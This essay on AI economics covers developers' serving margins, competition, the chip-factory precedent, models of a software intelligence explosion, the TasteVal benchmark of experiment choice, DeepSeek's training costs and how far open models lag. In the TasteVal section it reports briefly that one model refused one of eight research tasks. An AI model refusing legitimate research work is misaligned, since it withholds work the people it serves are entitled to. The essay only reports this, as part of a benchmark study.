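Margins on serving models have improved a good deal. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that in 2026 a megawatt of compute costs $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt that serves customers. GPT-4, by contrast, brought in less than it cost to run on the chips of its day.

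Developers use only about 40% of their compute for customers, by his estimate, and the rest for research and training. The $50 million therefore has to cover two and a half megawatts:

0.4 × $50 million = $20 million of revenue for each megawatt of all compute

That is more than the $10–15 million it costs, so revenue at this level would pay for the research compute as well. This comparison leaves out salaries, and the $50 million is a peak, so the usual margin is thinner. Still, the result is far better than OpenAI's in 2025.

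Part of the improvement comes from models doing more valuable work. Amodei gives the example of the drug company Novo Nordisk, which normally takes about nine weeks to write the report that follows a clinical trial. Claude drafted one in five minutes, and a person needed a few days to check it. Software developers adopted AI tools first, and Amodei thinks large companies in other industries could get far more out of existing models than they do.

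Wider adoption of that kind raises m without more spending on development, but it can only happen once. ChatGPT had close to a billion users at the end of 2025, and around six billion people use the internet, so new users can multiply its audience by six at most. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that people also send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. For users on a fixed monthly subscription, this raises the cost of serving them without raising what they pay.

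Cheaper inference also raises gross profit, if the developer can keep the saving. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that runs the company's models, cutting serving costs by 20%. In the same month OpenAI reduced the price of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, so customers would have to buy five times as much of it to bring in the same revenue. If Luna's serving cost had fallen by only 20%, the new price would cover that cost only if Luna's gross margin had been at least 75% before the changes. Lower prices help to pay for the next generation only when they bring in enough extra use, and Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) concludes that customers' total spending has to keep rising even as costs fall.

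### Why developers cannot stop to collect

Rivals shorten the time in which a model can earn money. Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5's base model within three months. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* adds that open-weight models can shorten this time further, and that each new model would return twice its cost at every scale only if customers paid enough more for it.

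Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, made a more basic objection to Amodei's accounting. He said a developer that stopped training new models would make about two months of profit, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. If so, part of the successor's cost is a cost of keeping today's customers, and an investor can't treat the current model as a separate profitable company, because taking out its profits would destroy the business.

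Amodei replied that margins can survive if there are few competitors. Entering the market takes perhaps $100 billion and rare skills, and a newcomer would push down the profits that attracted it. He expects three or perhaps four developers to remain, as in cloud computing, with models that differ more from one another than cloud services do. He allowed that anyone might be able to enter if AI models become able to build other models, although he thinks the same would then be true of most industries.

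Competition for chips stays just as strong when fewer companies compete for customers. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to outbid other buyers for a growing share of the world's compute, and thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million a megawatt to control 70% of it in 2028. Even $25 million is more than the $20 million of revenue in the calculation above. He also expects them to move compute from serving customers to research, which would reduce current revenue. The companies can afford both changes only if each megawatt earns much more than it does now.

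### Whether value grows as fast as cost

Because performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, the revenue argument holds only if value rises exponentially with performance. If all development costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, as those of final training runs have, each year's gain in performance must also multiply gross profit by 3.5.

Amodei believes that customers value models in roughly this way. He told Collison that ten times the spending might turn a model from a smart undergraduate into a smart PhD student, and that pharmaceutical companies often say the better one is worth about ten times as much to them. He thinks this is because value inside companies follows a power law, with much of it near the top of the hierarchy, and better models can do work closer to the top. He offered no data. Ordinary wages don't support the example, since employers pay people with PhDs well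 under ten times what they pay other graduates. The pay of top executives fits better, but a model would have to be able to do their jobs to be worth that much.

The objection is easier to examine using the length of tasks. The evaluation group METR rates a model by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If employers pay by the hour, a two-hour task is worth twice as much as a one-hour task. Suppose that each generation can do tasks twice as long as the last and costs three times as much. After five generations, the longest task is worth 32 times as much, and a generation costs 243 times as much.

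More generally, suppose value is proportional to task length raised to some power a. Doubling the length then multiplies value by 2ᵃ, and value keeps up with tripling costs only if

a ≥ log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.6

Whether a is that high depends on what the customer was doing before. A company whose model handles one-hour tasks can already split many two-hour tasks in half and have an employee join the pieces. A model that does the whole task saves only the joining, so doubling the task length much less than doubles the value. But if the employee's main work was dividing, checking and joining, the next improvement may make the job unnecessary and save the entire salary. Value would then stay fairly flat for a while and jump when models could work unsupervised. A company that must pay for a bigger model every year cannot easily survive on its own earnings through long stretches of weak returns between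 such jumps.

OpenAI's record shows revenue growing in step with compute. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, compares the two at the end of each year:

| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

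Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, takes this as evidence of a cycle in which compute improves models, better models bring customers, and customers' money buys more compute. She believes that more compute would have brought revenue faster. But a company also needs compute to serve its customers, so compute and revenue would rise together even if better models had added nothing. Revenue kept pace with compute for two years, but Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, which would take up most of the $10 billion in the last column and leave little to pay for anything else.

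Anthropic's earnings per megawatt are stronger evidence that value can outgrow cost, but they have more than one cause. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel said that revenue per megawatt would stall or fall if developers held back their best models, because rivals would catch up. Customers must therefore be paying partly for a lead over other models, which does not grow just because every model improves. Patel also thinks customers such as the trading firm Jane Street gain far more from the models than Anthropic does. A developer can capture more of that value only while its customers have no good alternative.

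### The precedent of chip factories

The semiconductor industry has faced rising costs per generation for decades. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Actual costs have risen somewhat more slowly, from around $1 billion for an advanced factory in the mid-1990s to around $20 billion in the early 2020s. Sales of each generation of chips largely paid for the factories that made the next, and the revenue argument is that AI will follow the same pattern.

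World chip sales grew only about fourfold over the same period, far less than the cost of a factory did. The industry coped by shrinking to a few manufacturers. Around 2000, more than twenty companies made the most advanced processors, and twenty years later only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still made them. GlobalFoundries, one of the last to leave, gave up developing its next generation in 2018. As a rough calculation, if sales quadrupled and the number of companies fell to a seventh, average sales per company rose 28-fold, enough to cover a twentyfold increase in the cost of a factory.

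AI developers could follow the same path, and Amodei's forecast of three or four survivors assumes something like it. Having fewer developers would reduce duplicated research and give each one more customers, but the gain is limited. If costs triple with each generation while the market only doubles, the ratio of costs to market size grows by half each time. Going from six developers to one would offset that growth for between four and five generations, after which no further consolidation would be possible.

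The comparison with chip making is weakest on speed. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, whereas the cost of final training runs has been doubling in less than seven months. Chip makers' customers had years to find uses for each generation. An old chip factory can also make cheaper chips for cars and appliances long after newer ones open, while an old model can lose its customers in months, although the data centre that trained it can be used to train its successor. Know-how also spreads more easily in AI. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that few technologies diffuse as fast as improvements in AI algorithms. A chip maker's methods are harder for a competitor to copy because they depend on machines and experienced staff.

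Chip makers also never needed a large part of the world economy to pay for their next factories. Amodei accepts that AI developers will eventually need this. He thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, but says spending on compute cannot keep tripling in an economy that grows much more slowly. At some point, in his words, "you run out of money in the economy", and developers will spend roughly the same on each new model as on the last. He and those who expect funding to slow AI therefore disagree mainly about how powerful the models will be by then.

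His forecasts also leave a funding gap before that point. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the industry might build 100 gigawatts of compute in 2028, at $10–15 billion a gigawatt each year, or $1–1.5 trillion annually. In the slowest scenario he finds plausible, AI revenue is still in the low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028 and reaches trillions only by 2030. Some of those gigawatts would serve other businesses, such as advertising, that can cover their own compute costs. For the rest, someone would have to cover a shortfall of hundreds of billions of dollars a year until the revenue arrived.

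## The case that AI can improve without more hardware spending

Amodei and the people who expect funding to slow AI both assume that each better model needs several times more compute, though they disagree about who can pay for it. People who expect a software-driven intelligence explosion reject that assumption. They think AI systems could keep improving one another on chips that investors have already bought.

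Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI can improve without more hardware spending. They define software as everything in an AI system except the hardware: training algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the programs that let a model use tools. They start from a future system that can do every task in AI research. The chips that trained it can also run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that a developer with enough compute to train a frontier model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expect millions within a few years. Whenever the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

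The first such systems may work slowly. If one needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to speed them up soon afterwards.

### How the loop speeds up or fades

The workforce grows with every improvement, but improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson compare the two effects using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort counts all the work done so far, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two.

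One example starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and three times as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if r ≈ 1.7 | Months | Papers needed if r ≈ 0.6 | Months |
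|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 54 | 6.8 |

When r is 1.7, the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each doubling, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, their times never add up to more than eight months, so the arithmetic gives infinite progress by then. When r is 0.6, the work grows faster than the workforce and each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before, so progress continues but slows.

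In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers share it:

time for the next doubling = time for the last × 2^(1/r − 1)

The multiplier is below 1 when r is above 1, and above 1 when r is below 1. When r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate.

Software cannot improve forever on a fixed set of chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient after AI takes over the research. In their model, the returns to software research (r) fall steadily as software approaches that limit, so even a software intelligence explosion would eventually slow.

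They estimate a 60% chance that such a takeover would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Much of this speed-up comes from the initial jump in research labour and does not require r to be above 1. They assume that 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each researcher, and that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At eight times the old speed, software advances as much in one year as it previously did in eight. They attribute half of all recent AI progress to software, so this equals four years of overall progress, even if r is exactly 1.

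Their median for r is 1.2, which adds little acceleration. They allow for researchers duplicating one another's work and for a shortage of compute, which reduces the exponent in the formula to about three-tenths of its size, so each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Progress could also be fast at first even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software still becomes about 32 times more efficient in ten months.

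### What the estimates of r rest on

All estimates of r come from research done by humans, since AI systems have not yet taken over the work. Eth and Davidson rely most on an Epoch AI study of computer vision, which compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Its estimate of r is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

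Davidson and Houlden then adjust the computer-vision figure for the situation they want to predict:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other work after training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with easy new discoveries | 1.7 |
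| The easiest improvements are used up by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that r is above 1. The result is close to the original measurement because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The doubling in the second row, for example, rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the same steps give an r of about 0.6, and the loop fades.

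Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate a return of about 1 by a simpler method. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, in which they include compute as well as people. But the estimates of algorithmic progress they review range from 1.5 times a year, for the basic training of small models, to 10 times a year, for all software. If effort triples each year, this range implies a return of between 0.4 and 2.1.

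Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether today's AI already helps research enough to sustain the loop. They estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if each point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points, and the company's engineers reported that AI had come to make them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, and conclude that the loop is strengthening but does not yet sustain itself. This conclusion depends on the return they chose. With a return of 2.1, the threshold would be about 7%, below the 9% implied by the engineers' reports.

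In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI argues that r combines capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, with efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks, and that neither can replace the other. Efficiency gains alone eventually leave more and more AI researchers waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks. Each therefore has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1.

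Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), using METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The estimated return on efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Most of the uncertainty that Tadepalli can trace to a single cause comes from the speed of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ about tenfold. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

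### When thinking is abundant and experiments are scarce

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that run their experiments. The main objection to the fixed-hardware loop is that researchers have to train models with a promising new method to find out whether it works, so a thousand times more researchers would compete for the same number of test runs. Running the AI researchers would also take chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

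Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the objection with a standard production function from economics:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is the compute for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking done by people and AI together. γ measures how much compute matters relative to thinking. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. When σ is close to 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

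Suppose compute and thinking matter equally, and compute stays fixed at 1 while thinking grows:

| Amount of thinking | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double research effort. The loop can then explode only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, a shortage of compute never stops the loop, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1 and that the two inputs are equally important.

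A σ only slightly below 1 makes the ceiling very high. At 0.9, research effort could grow 512-fold before reaching it. The objection is therefore strongest when σ is well below 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. This method gives an estimate of 2.58, which implies that experiments would not hold back the loop.

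The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so it measures experiments as research compute divided by training compute. Compute became cheaper per unit over the decade, but the cost of a test at the scale of the latest model rose faster than salaries. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

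The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute for most of them, so they set it at a third of training compute in every case, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption holds the number of experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong". The first version is also fragile, because its σ falls to 0.89 with another way of calculating compute prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

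Fixed hardware may also make better algorithms less useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for basic training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for models at the frontier, but only 1.5 a year for small models. In the extreme case, new algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and capability stops rising soon after compute does. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the gap could exist because researchers expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for algorithms that work best without it.

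### Doing more with each experiment

Supporters of the fixed-hardware view reply that researchers could run smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu's second version already allows for this. If experiments a thousandth of the size were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many, but this gain would come only once. To keep increasing the number of useful experiments, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs.

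More efficient code also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run far more tests at that scale. This gain disappears if useful tests must always be run near the scale of the newest model, because developers would use the same efficiency to make that model larger. Eth and Davidson therefore also point to fine-tuning, prompting and tools, which researchers can often test without training a large model from scratch.

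The same reasoning applies to the months a training run takes. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to shorten the run and the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

AI researchers could also choose experiments better, find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and learn more from each result. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their work by only 40%. In 2026 a benchmark directly measured skill at choosing experiments.

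### What TasteVal measured

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested writes no experiment code. It describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which runs it and reports back, so that differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

Each of the eight tasks is an open-ended AI research problem, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret but published one they did not use. In it, researchers select 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible. Researchers get 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and at most 120 hours in total.

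Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, after being paid to read the relevant research. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20 to reach the same score, the model was twice as efficient.

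Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven hardly changes the result. An attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

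A doubling every three months is a 16-fold gain in a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the trend continued and applied to frontier research, better experiments would make up for a halt in chip purchases several times over. But although recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, their final scores, measured against the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

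Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. They found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts didn't invent any either. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a known method and 8% changed one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for inventing a method to be worthwhile, so the result doesn't show whether people are better at it.

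Two other tests examined whether thinking can replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its computing efficiency rose by an estimated 38% for 53% more money. The interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so this is weak evidence that thinking can replace experiments. They also asked models to predict the scores of experiments, since a researcher who knows a result in advance need not run the test. Models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030.

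The tasks are easier to measure than most frontier research because each has a quick and reliable score, whereas researchers at a large developer often have to work out what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by half or slightly more, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The benchmark also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the skill of choosing one. Anthropic built a separate benchmark for part of that skill, using experienced researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Human researchers agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so even people provide only a rough standard for judging proposals.

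Jaffe and Sherburn then added their trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in what they call a naive extrapolation. If AI directs all the research, the loop sustains itself for most plausible values of the return from more capable AI researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to work that preceded the final training runs, so experiments probably exceed that share at the largest developers. On these figures, progress on fixed hardware would not keep accelerating while a third of research spending still went to people.

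## DeepSeek and whether frontier progress has to be expensive

Better algorithms have already made capable models much cheaper to build. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, linked to the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a model that scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests, and DeepSeek put its training cost at $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. According to *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost a record $600 billion of market value. Many investors had concluded that AI developers would need far fewer chips. If they were right, progress at today's pace does not require several times more spending on each generation, which is the first premise of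 the argument that funding will slow AI.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated the figure in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 each. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
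| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on the cluster, and the main stage lasted about 55 days. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) started from the model's size, which anyone can check by downloading it, and used ordinary scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours. Outsiders cannot verify how many tokens DeepSeek used, but the reported figure is consistent with known scaling laws.

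DeepSeek wrote that the total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much it matters.) The table also has no line for salaries or training the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3. At OpenAI and MiniMax, final runs made up 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, V3's R&D compute cost about $24–56 million.

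R1's published cost covers even less. The version of *DeepSeek-R1* published in Nature in September 2025 reports that training R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, took 512 H800s about 198 hours and cost $202,000 at the same $2 per GPU-hour. Creating examples for fine-tuning cost $10,000, and training R1 itself took about 80 hours and cost $82,000. The total of $294,000 excludes V3, from which R1 started, and earlier trials with a smaller model on other chips. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compares that total with Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million, but Altman was describing whole models, not just a last stage of training.

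Outside estimates of the V3 project's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* values DeepSeek's hardware at about $1 billion, based on SemiAnalysis's count of 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Renting that many chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million, and V3's training run would account for 0.6% of that amount.

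Amodei cautioned that the count might be wrong. It includes H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, and Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the export rules. It also includes H20s, which are better suited to serving models than to training them. But even a much smaller fleet would have cost far more than $5.6 million. At $20,000 a chip, the price Amodei's figures imply, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million.

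### Techniques that a richer developer can also use

DeepSeek saved the most calculation by using only a small part of the model at a time. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and picks eight. One more expert handles every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for any given token. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use:

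6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would take 18 times as much computation. The actual saving is smaller, because a conventional model of the same quality could have fewer parameters.

The design creates two problems. If the router sends most of the data to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle, so DeepSeek raised the router's scores for underused experts and lowered them for overloaded ones after every training step. The experts are also spread over many machines, and moving data between them would have taken about as long as the calculation, so DeepSeek had the chips calculate with one batch of data while sending another.

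DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which can in theory double the speed. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so one unusually large number in a group can cause the small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, which limits the rounding error to that block, and kept higher precision for the most sensitive steps. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

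A third saving mainly helps when the model is in use. To avoid repeating work as it writes, a language model keeps data on every earlier token in memory. V3 stores a compressed version of this data and reconstructs what it needs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this cuts the memory required by up to 93.3%, or about fifteenfold. The same chips can then serve more people or handle longer texts.

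Companies with many chips can use these methods too. If the methods let DeepSeek train a given model with a fifth of the compute, a competitor with a billion dollars could use them to train a model that would otherwise have cost five billion. DeepSeek has used its savings to build larger models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the largest V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3's. For very long texts, however, V4 needs only 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2.

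### Whether the price was a surprise

In January 2025, Amodei responded to the market panic over DeepSeek by arguing that the company had followed an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have been three to four times cheaper to train by then. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two, so it should have cost about an eighth as much. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30–40 million, an eighth is $4–5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported.

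The conclusion depends on the fourfold rate. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate V3 should have cost $9–12 million, which would mean DeepSeek did much better than the trend. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the expected cost is $5–7 million, about what DeepSeek reported. Amodei also runs a competitor and argued for stricter chip controls on China in the same essay.

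A comparison with GPT-4 doesn't rely on his private figures. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times as much as V3, which came out 21 months later. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.9 a year, or somewhat more if we account for V3's better performance. V3 was impressive engineering, but its efficiency fits the ordinary pace of algorithmic progress.

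Amodei expected developers to spend such savings on better models and to keep increasing their budgets. Developers have done so, and the cost of frontier training runs has since grown 3.5-fold a year. He also explained that R1 in particular was so cheap because training models to reason by reinforcement learning was new. Every developer was still spending little on it, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains, so several companies could catch up at once. Amodei predicted that this opportunity would end as developers raised their spending on reasoning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

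### Matching, leading and serving

DeepSeek's figures show what it costs to match a capability that another company has already demonstrated. That cost is low and falling. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, eleven times as much. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 compute estimate speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Still, even if training efficiency improved fourfold a year, that would explain only a twofold difference in compute over that period, so Moonshot probably had other advantages.

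Followers spend less partly because they know what works. When OpenAI released o1, competitors learned that reasoning training was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek's papers then described in detail how to do it. If a leader tries ten ideas at $10 million each and one succeeds, the discovery costs $100 million, but a follower who reads about it can reproduce it for $10 million. The follower also starts later, with better chips and software.

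Another is distillation, training a model on answers generated by a more capable one. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to teach reasoning to six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, going through them only two or three times. A follower that can collect enough answers can use this method without the cooperation of the more capable model's owner. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

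The first developer to reach a capability pays for failed ideas, unreleased models and large experiments that followers avoid. DeepSeek's figures are weak evidence of these costs, because V3 and R1 roughly matched models that already existed. DeepSeek did lead in efficiency, where V3's methods were real advances, but it did not publish what they had cost to develop. If the leader stops spending, followers can still catch up cheaply, but to go further they have to pay for their own failed experiments, without a stronger model to distil.

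Serving a model costs money for as long as people use it, however cheaply it was trained. Even when the parameters are free, someone has to supply the chips to run them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to generate text with AI is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. Because chips are this scarce, DeepSeek's memory savings may affect its competitors' finances more than the amount it spent on training. A company that serves twice as many customers per chip can charge less and still pay the market price for compute.

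### How far the followers are behind

Estimates of the lag vary with what they measure. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index, up from three months in October 2025. The gap looks larger in index points, where it averaged 8, as much as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

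*How far behind are open models* measures, on 17 benchmarks, the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores in September 2024, and R1 reached them 4.3 months later. The recent lag is about twice as long on benchmarks with secret questions as on public ones. Open-model developers may be training too closely to the public tests, although faults at the outside companies that run open models could also lower those models' scores on secret tests.

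CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months, based on reasoning tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has since reported two longer lags in particular skills.

| Test | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
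| Nine public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
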